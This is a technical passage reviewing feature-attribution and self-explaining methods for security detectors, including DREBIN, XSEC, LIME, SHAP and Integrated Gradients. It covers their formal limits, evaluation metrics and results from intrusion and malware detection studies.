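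DREBIN classifies an app as malware if the sum of its feature weights exceeds a threshold. While adding up the weights, it keeps the features with the largest ones and uses templates to describe them in sentences such as "App uses hardware feature camera." Explaining the decision takes almost no extra time, so a phone can do it.

For the GoldDream malware family, the top features were a call that sends text messages (1.07), the address of an outside server (0.93), permission to delete apps (0.58), a trigger on incoming messages (0.56) and a call that reads the subscriber's identity (0.53). These features match the family's known behavior quite well.

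The weights are exactly what the model uses, but a list of the largest ones can still mislead. For the FakeInstaller malware family, four of the top five features concern text messages or the telephone hardware they require, so one ability appears as four separate reasons. The list also includes only features that push the score toward malware. Arp and colleagues found that false alarms often came from apps with very little benign behavior, which therefore had few features to lower the score. The explanation doesn't show that the absence of those features helped cause the alarm.

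A linear sum can't reproduce the login detector either. If a new country adds 0.08, a new device 0.08 and a large download 0.04, the three together score 0.22, far below the detector's 0.90. A designer would have to add a feature for the combination by hand. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (2018) instead extends the search for influential features from linear detectors to any black-box model, which makes the explanation post hoc again.

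Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, tried to keep the flexibility of a neural network. Their design, XSEC, learns a number of patterns, or prototypes, for each class. Every prototype has a mask that selects a few features and ignores the rest. To score an event, XSEC applies each mask, passes the selected features through a neural network called an encoder, and measures how close the result is to the prototype:

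sⱼ = log[ (dⱼ² + 1) / (dⱼ² + ε) ]

where dⱼ is the distance and ε is a small constant. A close match gives a high similarity. A final layer turns the similarities into class probabilities, so the verdict depends entirely on them. The explanation adds up the masks of the best-matching prototypes for the predicted class, each multiplied by its similarity:

w = Σ sⱼ mⱼ

If the login matched a prototype for "new country and new device" with a similarity of 2.0 and one for "new country and large download" with 0.5, the importance scores would be 2.5 for the country, 2.0 for the device and 0.5 for the download. These importance scores don't add up to the login's score and aren't meant to.

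XSEC produces its explanation in the same pass through the model as its verdict, without random sampling, so once trained it always gives the same answer for the same input. In the researchers' tests, this design reduced accuracy only slightly. But the masks are fixed after training. With ten prototypes per class and the best three used in each explanation, explanations of malicious verdicts can draw on at most 120 combinations of masks.

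XSEC is also less transparent than DREBIN. Its encoder is still an ordinary neural network, and every feature that a mask selects gets equal credit for that match, however the encoder used it. The explanation omits the final layer's weights, which are part of the calculation that produced the verdict. XSEC does show which features reached each prototype. For one malicious connection, its list included "minimum time to live = 254", the same kind of hop counter that analysts in the Oslo interviews found unhelpful.

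### What a customer can compute

A SOC that trains its own detector can use any of these methods. Many SOCs buy a detector instead, and some vendors provide only a verdict, with no score and no way to submit altered events.

A customer who sees only the verdict and not the score loses information about how much each feature mattered, even if they can still test altered events. At a threshold of 0.60, the login detector's verdict is "alert" when all three features are present and "no alert" for the other seven combinations. Shapley values calculated from those verdicts are one third for each feature, so they no longer show that the new country had more influence on the score than the download (0.35 against 0.18).

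A customer who can't submit altered events has only the model's verdicts on its own past activity. It can train a decision tree on those verdicts, using features from its own telemetry. But if every login from a new device also came from a new country, the customer can't tell from the data which of the two the vendor's model used. It could stage a harmless test, such as logging in to a spare account from a new laptop at the office, and see whether an alert follows. Staging tests is practical for a few questions, but not for the thousands of queries that LIME makes.

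The last column of the table applies to a customer that has its own telemetry and the vendor's verdicts, but no scores, model files or way to submit altered events.

| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs | Customer who sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | How far does this score fall without the feature? | Scores for altered events | No |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have prevented the alert? | Verdicts on altered events | A few cases, through staged tests |
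| LIME | Which simple sum best imitates the detector near this event? | Scores for many altered events | No |
| LEMNA | Which of several local sums fits best here, with neighboring features grouped? | Scores for many altered events | No |
| Kernel SHAP | How much of the score's rise above a baseline should each feature get? | Scores for many altered events; background events | No |
| Tree SHAP, Deep SHAP | The same question as Kernel SHAP, for particular model types | Model internals; usually background events | No |
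| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | How does the score build up between a reference and this event? | Model internals; a reference event | No |
| Similar examples | Which past events resemble this one, and how did they turn out? | Stored events and outcomes; internals to measure similarity as the model does | Yes, using its own features |
| Extracted rule | Which conditions are enough to keep this verdict? | Verdicts on many altered events | Rough guesses from past events |
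| Extracted tree | Which simple set of questions reproduces the detector's verdicts? | Verdicts on many events | Yes, but correlated features may mislead |
| Reconstruction errors | Which values differed from what the detector expected? | The reconstructed values | No |
| PROVEX | Which recorded actions influenced the anomaly score? | Model internals and the provenance graph | No |
| DREBIN | What did each feature add to the score? | The model's weights, or an explanation from the vendor | Only if the vendor includes it |
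| XSEC | Which learned patterns did the event match, and through which features? | The masks and similarities, or an explanation from the vendor | Only if the vendor includes it |

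## Formal limits on explaining a black-box classifier

LIME and Kernel SHAP explain an alert by running the detector on altered versions of the event. Some of these altered events describe traffic that no network could carry, yet the detector's scores for them can change the explanation. Researchers have proved several limits of this kind. More computing power does not remove them, but a SOC can avoid some by asking a narrower question.

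### A packet that cannot exist

TCP is the transport protocol behind most web and email traffic. Its packets carry several flags, and the SYN flag marks a request to open a connection. Packets of other protocols have no SYN flag, so a detector with the features "is TCP" and "SYN flag set" can receive only three of the four combinations. Suppose two models score them as follows:

| Is TCP | SYN flag set | Possible? | Model F | Model G |
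|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |

Model F requires both features, while model G uses only the SYN flag. They raise the same alerts on real traffic, so no one could tell them apart using a log of real packets.

The explanations of an alert on a TCP packet with the SYN flag do differ. With "neither feature" as the baseline, the Shapley values average each feature's effect over the two possible orders:

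- **Model F:** TCP gets ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 0.5, and SYN gets ½[(1 − 0) + (0 − 0)] = 0.5.
- **Model G:** TCP gets ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0, and SYN gets ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1.

The difference comes entirely from the order that adds the SYN flag first, because that order requires scoring the impossible packet. LIME gives the same two answers if it weights all four combinations equally.

The training data contain no examples of that packet, so training doesn't determine its score, which depends instead on the type of model and its random starting weights. Both sets of Shapley values are correct for their models' formulas. An analyst could conclude from the first set that the protocol was half the reason for the alert, but that conclusion makes no difference on real traffic.

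### Keeping queries within the rules

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, call this problem domain blindness. They start from a list of rules that a traffic record must obey. For example, durations can't be negative, the largest packet can't be smaller than the average one, and TCP flags must be zero outside TCP. If an explanation method queries only inputs that obey the rules, and two models give the same replies to all such queries, the method must return the same explanation for both models. In symbols:

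If Q(f, x, ω) ⊆ V and f ≡ g on V, then E(f, x, ω) = E(g, x, ω)

Here V is the set of inputs that satisfy the rules, E is the explanation method, x is the event, and ω is the method's random choices. Q is the set of inputs that the method queries, and f ≡ g on V means that models f and g return the same response to every query in V.

This "valid-query invariance" follows from comparing two runs of the method, one on each model, with the same event and random seed. The first query is the same in both runs because there are no replies yet. This query obeys the rules, so the replies match. Matching replies lead to the same second query, and so on until both runs stop at the same step with identical records. The method computes its explanation from these records, so the explanations are also identical.

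The proof assumes the method stops after finitely many queries and has no other access to the model. The method's choices can depend only on the event, the random seed and earlier replies. A reply includes everything the method uses, which for Integrated Gradients means gradients as well as scores. El-Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of two models, f(u, v) = 0 and g(u, v) = v, under the rule v = 0. Both score 0 wherever the rule holds, but their gradients with respect to v are 0 and 1.

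The guarantee weakens quickly once queries break the rules. With shared random choices, the explanations of two such models can differ only in runs that contain a rule-breaking query. But if 1% of LIME's altered copies break a rule, about 99% of 500-copy runs contain at least one such copy.

A method can satisfy the theorem and still be wrong. For example, a method that ignored the model and attributed every alert to the SYN flag would satisfy it. There is also more than one way to repair the impossible packet. Clearing its SYN flag gives both models attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, while changing its protocol to TCP gives both 0 and 1. Either repair makes the explanations agree, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one.

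An input can also satisfy the rules and still be impossible. The paper's example rules would allow a one-packet connection whose longest and shortest packets have different lengths. El-Mahmoud and colleagues therefore distinguish between satisfying the rules, resembling observed data, and being something real traffic could produce, but they tested only whether inputs satisfy the rules.

### Results on four intrusion datasets

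The researchers built protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Their version of LIME picks a protocol, draws the discrete features from training records with that protocol, adds noise to the numeric features and repairs any remaining violations. They compared it with ordinary LIME on four public datasets, using a neural network, a random forest and boosted decision trees on each.

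In six of these twelve settings, covering two of the four datasets, ordinary LIME had perfect repeatability, meaning that repeated runs always listed the same top features. The protocol-aware version averaged only 0.575 in those settings, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. In the other six settings, it raised average repeatability from 0.31 to 0.58. Because LIME samples at random, its perfect repeatability is a reason to inspect the altered copies it sampled, which would be needed to find the cause.

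El-Mahmoud and colleagues also measured faithfulness by replacing top-ranked features with their average values and checking whether larger attributions went with larger drops in the score. The correlation changed sign in five of the twelve settings, including all four with the neural network. In one setting it went from 0.49 to −0.30, so the features that LIME ranked higher tended to affect the score less. However, three of the five changes start or end within 0.07 of zero, and the paper gives no margins of error. The test can also create impossible records, such as a packet that is 80% TCP, so it can't establish which version of LIME is more faithful.

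Different combinations of model and explanation method rarely identified the same features as most important. Across 66 pairs of combinations per dataset, the average overlap between top-five lists ranged from 0.168 to 0.322. Many of those pairs compare different models, which may use different features to reach the same classification. But LIME and SHAP also ranked features differently for the same neural network, with a correlation of −0.137 on one dataset.

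These experiments show that explanations depend heavily on which inputs a method queries. They don't show how much of the effect comes from impossible inputs, because protocol-aware LIME changed the sampling and the repairs together, and nobody counted how often ordinary LIME generated impossible inputs. Another test compared explanations of records before and after they were altered to evade the neural network and then repaired. Explanations from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were more stable in the protocol-aware versions, while those from LIME and SHAP were less stable. The protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT don't repair their queries. They mainly replace the all-zero reference with a training record near the decision threshold, so a better reference may matter more than enforcing the protocol rules.

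Protocol-aware LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, versus about 0.1 seconds for ordinary LIME. Explaining the example detector's 1,010 daily alerts with the protocol-aware version would take just under half an hour of computing.

### Why adding up correctly is not enough

Attributions can mislead even if every query describes a possible event. A hypothetical detector whose only feature is download size scores 0.10 at a reference size of 0.3 GB and 0.90 at 2.4 GB. Any method whose attributions must add up to the change in score therefore assigns 0.80 to download size.

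Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a slightly larger download would have looked more suspicious. The answer is yes if the score rises steadily with size, but no if the score peaks at 2 GB and then falls, perhaps because the largest transfers in the training data were backups. The attribution is 0.80 in both cases, so the analyst can't use it to tell which answer is right.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general result. It covers every method with two properties:

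- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the score minus the average score over a baseline, Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns questions about how a model behaves near one event. For example, someone trying to change a decision wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score, and an engineer looking for shortcuts the model should not have learned wants to know whether the score responds to a feature at all.

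Suppose a user answers such a question from the attributions alone. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed chances of a correct answer when the truth is yes and when it is no. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has a 50% chance of recognizing a rising score and a 50% chance of recognizing one that doesn't rise, and no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better combination. If a method guarantees a 90% chance of recognizing a rising score, it can guarantee at most a 10% chance of recognizing one that doesn't rise.

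The proof relies on changing a model's behavior far from the event while preserving it nearby. When a model depends on only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the model's score at the event minus its average score over the baseline. The distant changes can shift this average enough to produce any desired attribution. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the event and have the same attribution.

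The theorem requires numeric features that can vary continuously near the event, a baseline that extends beyond that neighborhood, and a type of model that can fit nonlinear functions, as most neural networks can. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to features with many discrete values. It does not cover the login detector's three yes-or-no features, and attributions are reliable for linear models. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it rules out a general guarantee that attributions are reliable but does not show that any particular attribution is misleading.

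Their experiments suggest that the problem is common in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, none of them from security, and asked both kinds of question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because they describe the model near the event, but they were no better than chance on images.

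### Testing the stated question

Someone who can state a question precisely can often answer it by running the model. For the login alert, a single run is enough to test whether one feature was necessary.

For numeric features, Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs a reliable answer takes. Suppose the question is whether the score changes by at least ε when a feature changes by up to δ, and the score can't change faster than L times the feature. After n random tests, the chance of detecting such a change is at least

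1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports a change that isn't there. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features with the same limits, their estimate is about 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%. Doing that for all 1,010 alerts would take some 20 million runs a day, twenty times the detector's normal workload, so direct testing suits a few important alerts or a periodic audit.

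A tester can also create impossible inputs by accident. For example, if a tester changes a packet's protocol from TCP to see whether it would still have raised an alert, but leaves the SYN flag set, the result doesn't apply to real traffic, because only TCP packets have a SYN flag.

### Zero credit for the deciding feature

Other critics have challenged Shapley values with models small enough to check by hand. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes one with two features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0.

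For the input where both features are 1, the first feature alone guarantees the output. With all inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.75 if neither feature is known, 1 if only the first is known, and 1.25 if only the second is. The SHAP values are therefore:

φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0.75) + (1 − 1.25)] = 0

φ₂ = ½[(1.25 − 0.75) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

The feature that determined the output gets no credit, and a feature that could not have changed the output gets all of it. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples for continuous models, so the problem isn't limited to small tables.

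*Explainability is Not a Game* shows that changes to unrelated cases can also reorder an explanation. Two decision trees predict how many extracurricular activities a student takes up, and both predict one for every honors student. They differ only for arts students without honors. For an honors student from an urban household who studies science, the SHAP values in the first tree are 0 for honors, 0.08 for the urban household and −0.50 for science. In the second tree they are 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22. Ranked by magnitude, honors status moves from last to first.

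The same article checked every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features for several kinds of misleading score. One kind occurred in more than 99% of the functions and another in 1.9%. None of the functions showed the extreme case, in which every feature that matters scores zero and every feature that doesn't matter gets a nonzero score.

These critics call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to measure that. In the two-feature model, learning that the first feature is 1 raises the expected output by 0.25 if the second is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if the second is known. Zero is the correct average of those effects, but a poor explanation of what decided this case. Létoffé and colleagues also quote users who defend SHAP by citing useful discoveries made with it,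 and respond that popularity can't establish rigor.

The critics would keep Shapley values but apply them to a different quantity. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the fault to SHAP's use of the model's average output as the quantity divided among the features. It proposes replacing that with a quantity that is 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature model, this gives the first feature 1 and the second 0, as intuition suggests.

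The corrected scores are slow to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier, so no score that always gives irrelevant features zero can be computed quickly in general. Létoffé and colleagues estimate their version by sampling. They compared its feature rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. The average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was near zero for handwritten digits but 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, so their report of "essentially no correlation" overstates the results.

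The logical definition also depends on whether the impossible packet is counted. If a guarantee must hold for every combination of features, model F's alert requires both TCP and SYN, while model G's requires only SYN. If it must hold only for packets that can occur, SYN is sufficient in both models. Létoffé and colleagues offer a version that checks guarantees against a sample of inputs, which avoids the problem if the sample contains only real traffic.

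### Truth about the model and truth about the attack

Any explanation based only on the scores of possible packets must treat models F and G alike, so it can't reveal that only F uses the protocol. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data depends on what it is for. Two of them, Lundberg and Lee, introduced SHAP and so had a stake in defending it, but the team also tested the argument.

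Shapley methods can fill in a missing feature in two ways. The interventional way breaks the links between features, which can produce impossible inputs. The observational way keeps the links by averaging over cases that match the known features. If the three possible packets are equally common, the observational Shapley values are about 0.08 for TCP and 0.58 for SYN in both models. TCP gets some credit in model G, which never uses the protocol, because TCP is correlated with the SYN flag.

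In the first test, a model predicted which borrowers would default. Changing the features that the interventional values ranked highest lowered the predicted risk much more than changing those that the observational values ranked highest. In the second test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and the observational values identified more of the 40. Interventional values were therefore better for influencing the model, while observational values were better for learning about the process behind the data.

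A detection engineer usually needs to know how the model behaves, sometimes even on "impossible" inputs. If a fault erases the protocol field and software fills the gap with zero, the detector receives a record that has a SYN flag but is not marked as TCP. Model F then misses the connection request, while model G still raises an alert.

Correlated features also make it harder to give one lasting account of which features matter. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are correlated, no method can rank all of them both faithfully and stably. The proof relies on equally good models that use different features. A detector might therefore rely on "new device" one week and "new country" after retraining, without any change in accuracy. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes giving credit to groups of features instead. For the packet, the group "TCP with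 SYN" would get the full 1 in both models without requiring an impossible query, but the engineer would no longer learn which feature in the group the model used.

None of these attributions shows an analyst whether an alert reflects a real attack. "SYN flag: 1.0" is a perfectly faithful explanation of model G's alert, but it is not evidence of an attack, because every ordinary TCP connection begins with a SYN packet.

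El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared explanations on one dataset with specialists' lists of six to eight relevant features for each type of attack. The best combination for password guessing over SSH, a remote-login protocol, placed 63% of the listed features in its top 15. Protocol-aware LIME averaged 6% across all attacks. A low figure could mean that the explanation is unfaithful, or that it is faithful and the detector recognizes the attack by something else, such as a quirk of how the dataset's creators generated it. Comparing explanations with a specialist's list can't distinguish the two, so an engineer would also have to alter the listed features and see whether the detector's score changes.

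## Laboratory tests of explanation methods on security data

Laboratory tests check whether a model behaves as it would if an explanation were correct. For example, if an explanation correctly identifies the features behind a neural network's score of 0.93, the score should fall when software removes those features. Researchers test explanations indirectly because they would already have to understand the network to know the true reasons for its score.

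Security researchers take most of their measures for evaluating explanation methods from *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019). Later studies have changed both the measures and the detectors, and have found different methods to perform best.

### How to score an explanation

Warnecke and colleagues call their removal test descriptive accuracy. Software sets the k highest-ranked features of an event to zero and reruns the detector:

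DAₖ(x) = f(x with its top k features set to 0)

The faster the score falls as k grows, the better the explanation. Suppose one method ranks the features of the login alert as country, device, download, and another puts the download first:

| Order of removal | Nothing removed | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, device, download | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Download, country, device | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

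The area under each curve summarizes the result, and a lower area is better. Averaging each pair of neighboring scores, and then averaging those three figures, gives an area of 0.24 for the ranking that starts with the country and 0.35 for the one that starts with the download.

This test scores only the order in which a method ranks the features. The login's Shapley values, LIME weights and single-feature drops all give the same order, so they all score 0.24. The test can't show which of these numbers an analyst should see.

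A researcher can also test an explanation by keeping only the top features. Removing the country and the device cuts the login's score to 0.06, so an explanation that names those two does well in the removal test. But a login with only those two features scores 0.50, below the threshold of 0.60, so the same explanation fails the keep test. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025), a survey of graph-based detectors, calls the change in prediction after removal Fidelity⁺ and the change after keeping only the explanation Fidelity⁻.

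*Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification* (2025) describes fidelity as how often a model repeats its original prediction when software masks all but the top bytes, but its printed formula compares the new prediction with the true label. Under that formula, an explanation that faithfully accounts for a wrong prediction counts as a failure.

Warnecke and colleagues added five other measures:

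- **Sparsity** is how few features get substantial credit. Software scales the attributions to run from −1 to 1 and computes the share that lies within a distance r of zero, for every r from 0 to 1. The area under that curve approaches 1 when nearly all features get almost nothing.
- **Completeness** is whether the method can produce a usable explanation for every input. (Bilodeau and colleagues used the same word for attributions that add up to the score.)
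- **Stability** is the average overlap between the top k features of repeated runs on the same event, |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / k.
- **Efficiency** is the running time per explanation.
- **Robustness** is whether an attacker can change the explanation and leave the verdict alone. One known attack looks for a change δ that minimizes d(g(x + δ), e) + γ d′(f(x + δ), f(x)), where g is the explanation method, e is the explanation the attacker wants to appear, γ is a weight, and d and d′ measure distance.

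A method that always named the same feature, regardless of the detector, could do well on all five, and only a removal or keep test would reveal the flaw.

### Access to the model's internals won in 2019

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four neural networks from earlier research. Two detect Android malware, one from a list of app features and the other from raw program code. The third detects malicious PDFs, and the fourth finds vulnerabilities in source code.

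The comparison covered three methods that use only the networks' outputs (LIME, SHAP and LEMNA) and three that use their internals (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients (IG) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)). LRP passes the output score back through the network to the features, keeping the total the same at every layer. The table shows averages over the four systems.

| Method | Removal test (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
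|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| IG | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

IG and LRP performed best overall. Their lead was largest on raw Android code, where removing the features the other methods ranked highest made little difference to the classifier's prediction. On the vulnerability finder, LIME performed as well as IG.

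The methods that sample at random were unstable. On average, two runs of the same method on the same input shared fewer than half of their top features. On raw Android code, where one app can have over 500,000 features, the overlap was 4% for LIME and below 2% for LEMNA and SHAP. LEMNA also took about an hour to explain the largest app.

Completeness failed mainly for benign verdicts. To fit their simple models, the sampling methods need some altered copies that get the opposite verdict, and 5% of the copies was sometimes enough. But switching off features of a benign app rarely makes it look malicious, and in one dataset only 31% of benign apps reached 5%. For one benign app, SHAP returned zero for every feature. This is a problem for anyone investigating a missed attack, who needs to know why the detector classified a file as benign.

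Warnecke and colleagues rated none of the six methods as robust. They based these ratings on other researchers' attacks, which would be harder to carry out on yes-or-no features than on images.

They advised using IG or LRP when the detector's internals are available and LIME when they aren't. A customer who can query a detector without limit can also train an imitation on its predictions and explain the imitation with LRP. In their tests, the top ten features for the imitation overlapped with those for the original by about 70% for Android apps and 55% for PDFs.

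Later results have weakened the case for IG. Bilodeau and colleagues found that it did little better than guessing when used to infer how a model behaves near an event, which the removal test doesn't measure. IG has also scored below other methods in some removal tests on other detectors.

### Detectors that use earlier traffic

The four systems in the 2019 comparison each judged one file or piece of code at a time. Many network detectors also take earlier traffic into account, and Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *xNIDS*, designed an explanation method for them. It looks for a small set of earlier inputs that nearly reproduces the original score, then samples more heavily around the recent ones. Finally it fits a linear model that minimizes

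(1/2n) ‖y − g‖² + (1 − α)λ Σ √p_q ‖β_q‖₂ + αλ ‖β‖₁

where y holds the detector's scores for n altered samples, g the linear model's predictions, β the feature weights, and β_q the weights of the p_q features in group q. The middle term drops whole groups of related features, such as everything to do with TCP, and the last term drops single features. The constants λ and α set the strength and balance of the two penalties.

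Wei and colleagues tested xNIDS and five other explanation methods on four network detectors. The average area under the curve in the removal test, where lower is better, was 0.35 for xNIDS, 0.45 for LRP, 0.58 for LIME, 0.60 for SHAP, 0.63 for IG and 0.74 for LEMNA. IG ranked fifth, though it had ranked first in an earlier test.

Wei and colleagues also changed the removal test. When they set the top features of benign traffic to zero, the detectors flagged only 3% to 8% of the altered samples, so the test barely separated good explanations of benign verdicts from bad ones. They therefore replaced those features with values from the nearest malicious sample, which raised the share flagged to between 22% and 28%.

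They also estimated that 26% to 36% of malicious samples can't be explained properly from the current input alone. One example is a scan that probes a network with several protocols, since each packet uses only one of them.

### From an explanation to a blocking rule

Wei and colleagues went further than most and used the explanations to write firewall rules. Their software takes the features that the explanation identifies as important, such as a source address and the SYN flag. It counts packets by address, port and protocol to determine whether the rule should cover one flow, one machine or many machines. The operator chooses how aggressively to block, and the software translates the rule into a particular firewall's format, with a time limit if the firewall supports one. For a flood of connection requests, the rule drops SYN packets from one address to another and doesn't affect other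 traffic.

On recorded attacks, the most cautious setting blocked 74% of malicious traffic and 0.3% of benign traffic. The middle setting blocked 96% of malicious traffic and 1.5% of benign traffic. If those rates held for the example detector's million daily events, the middle setting would block about 14,600 benign events a day to stop nine or ten malicious ones.

After the researchers used the explanations to troubleshoot errors, the benign share fell below 0.04% for both settings, or up to 400 events a day. Some of the drop came from narrower blocking rules rather than better detection. In the largest group of errors, the detector still flagged the same 137,583 harmless samples from infected machines, but the rules no longer blocked them. In another group, retraining on additional data cut false positives from 35,676 to 1,192.

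More than 90% of explanations took under 600 milliseconds and writing a rule took about 25 milliseconds, which is fast enough for automatic blocking. The experiment is good evidence that the whole process can work on recorded traffic, but weaker evidence for the explanations, because packet counts and the operator's setting also shape each rule. Wei and colleagues compared their rules with those of an older signature-based system, but not with rules built from LIME's or LRP's explanations.

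### Real alerts from a university SOC

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) used alerts that Suricata rules at Tallinn University of Technology raised over 60 days in early 2022. The researchers trained an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, to classify groups of alerts as important or irrelevant. It misclassified 15 of 4,000 test cases. They then scored four explanation methods on 2,000 cases.

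Their main measure of faithfulness replaces random sets of features with baseline values and compares the effect with the attributions:

corr( Σ attributions in the set, f(x) − f(x with the set at baseline) )

This evaluation uses the size of the attributions as well as their order, unlike the 2019 removal test. Monotonicity measures how consistently the model's output follows the ranking as software adds features back. Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation among similar alerts. Entropy measures how widely the attribution is spread across features.

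| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Entropy (lower is better) | Analysts' five features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.362 | 3.03 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.025 | 2.47 | 47% |
| IG | 0.18 | 74% | 0.177 | 2.17 | 34% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 68% |

DeepLIFT scored best on every metric except entropy. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 2.17 corresponds to about nine equally important features and 3.03 to about 21, so even the most concise method gave analysts a fair number of features to review.

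The gap between DeepLIFT and IG is odd, because Warnecke and colleagues left DeepLIFT out of their comparison since it was so similar to IG. The choice of reference input may explain the gap, but Kalakoti and colleagues don't specify theirs. On other networks, El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that IG ranked above DeepLIFT with one reference input and below it with another.

Analysts at the SOC named five features that they use to judge an alert, and the last column shows what share of them appeared in each method's top five. The analysts' list is the closest available substitute for a correct answer. A score of 68% is far better than chance, given about 40 features. But people had also labeled the training data, probably with the same features in mind. If the model had relied on other features, a faithful explanation would have scored badly.

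*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) builds a similar preference into its method, which aims to explain alerts in line with analysts' domain knowledge. Such explanations should be easier to read, but they could hide the cases where the detector based an alert on something analysts would not expect.

A related measure in the Tallinn study, the share of total attribution that goes to the analysts' features, is unreliable because positive and negative attributions can cancel out and leave a total near zero. With attributions of 0.50 and −0.49, for example, the total is 0.01 and the first feature's "share" is 50. DeepLIFT's average share was 0.78, with a standard deviation of 25.

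The study's extremely small p-values show that DeepLIFT's lead was consistent across alerts. But all the alerts went through one trained network, so another method could still perform best on a different network.

### XSEC on five security tasks

Shreekumar and colleagues compared their self-explaining design, XSEC, with nine other methods on malicious PDFs, phishing sites, network intrusions, Windows malware families and types of network attack. They used three tests of faithfulness:

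- Keep the top features and randomize the rest. The verdict should stay the same.
- Insert the top features into an event from another class. The verdict should change to the original event's class.
- Randomize the top features and keep the rest. The verdict should change.

XSEC performed best on the keep test for three of the five tasks and on the insertion test for one. Occlusion, a simple method that removes one feature at a time, performed best on the removal test. XSEC was not the sparsest method on any task, although some of the sparser methods were less faithful.

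It scored a perfect 1.0 on stability, but so did six of its competitors, including IG and occlusion. Any method without randomness gets this score automatically.

Shreekumar and colleagues report that XSEC reduces explanation time by a factor of 3 to 10 on average, but their timings for the five tasks vary more widely. On average, IG took about 4 times as long as XSEC, LIME about 30 times and SHAP about 130 times. Plain gradients took about a third as long as XSEC.

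For PDFs, XSEC took about 1.7 milliseconds per explanation on a laptop, and LIME took about 97. Explaining the example detector's 1,010 daily alerts would take under two seconds with XSEC and about 100 seconds with LIME, a difference few SOCs would notice. Explaining all one million events would take 28 minutes with XSEC and 27 hours with LIME.

On phishing sites, the self-explaining design XSEC was slightly less accurate than the best ordinary network (93.9% against 96.5%), but its false-positive rate was more than twice as high (7.1% against 3.1%). That difference amounts to 4,000 additional false alerts for every 100,000 legitimate pages. On network traffic, the two performed almost equally.

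### Malware files and provenance graphs

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, changed the data around a detector and left the detector alone. They studied the observational form of SHAP, which keeps the links between features. Suppose a detector uses only one feature, and m − 1 other columns in the table contain the same information. They proved that each of the m columns then gets

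φ = [score − average score] / m

If a file's byte pattern alone had a credit of 0.60, adding three redundant columns that the detector does not use would reduce that credit to 0.15 and give each added column 0.15. In an experiment with two malware detectors built from boosted decision trees, credit moved away from the features the detectors used almost exactly as the formula predicts, while detection performance stayed the same.

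Sparsity scores and top-ten lists therefore depend partly on how many overlapping columns the engineers happened to include. A removal test can catch the problem, because removing a column the detector ignores does not change its output.

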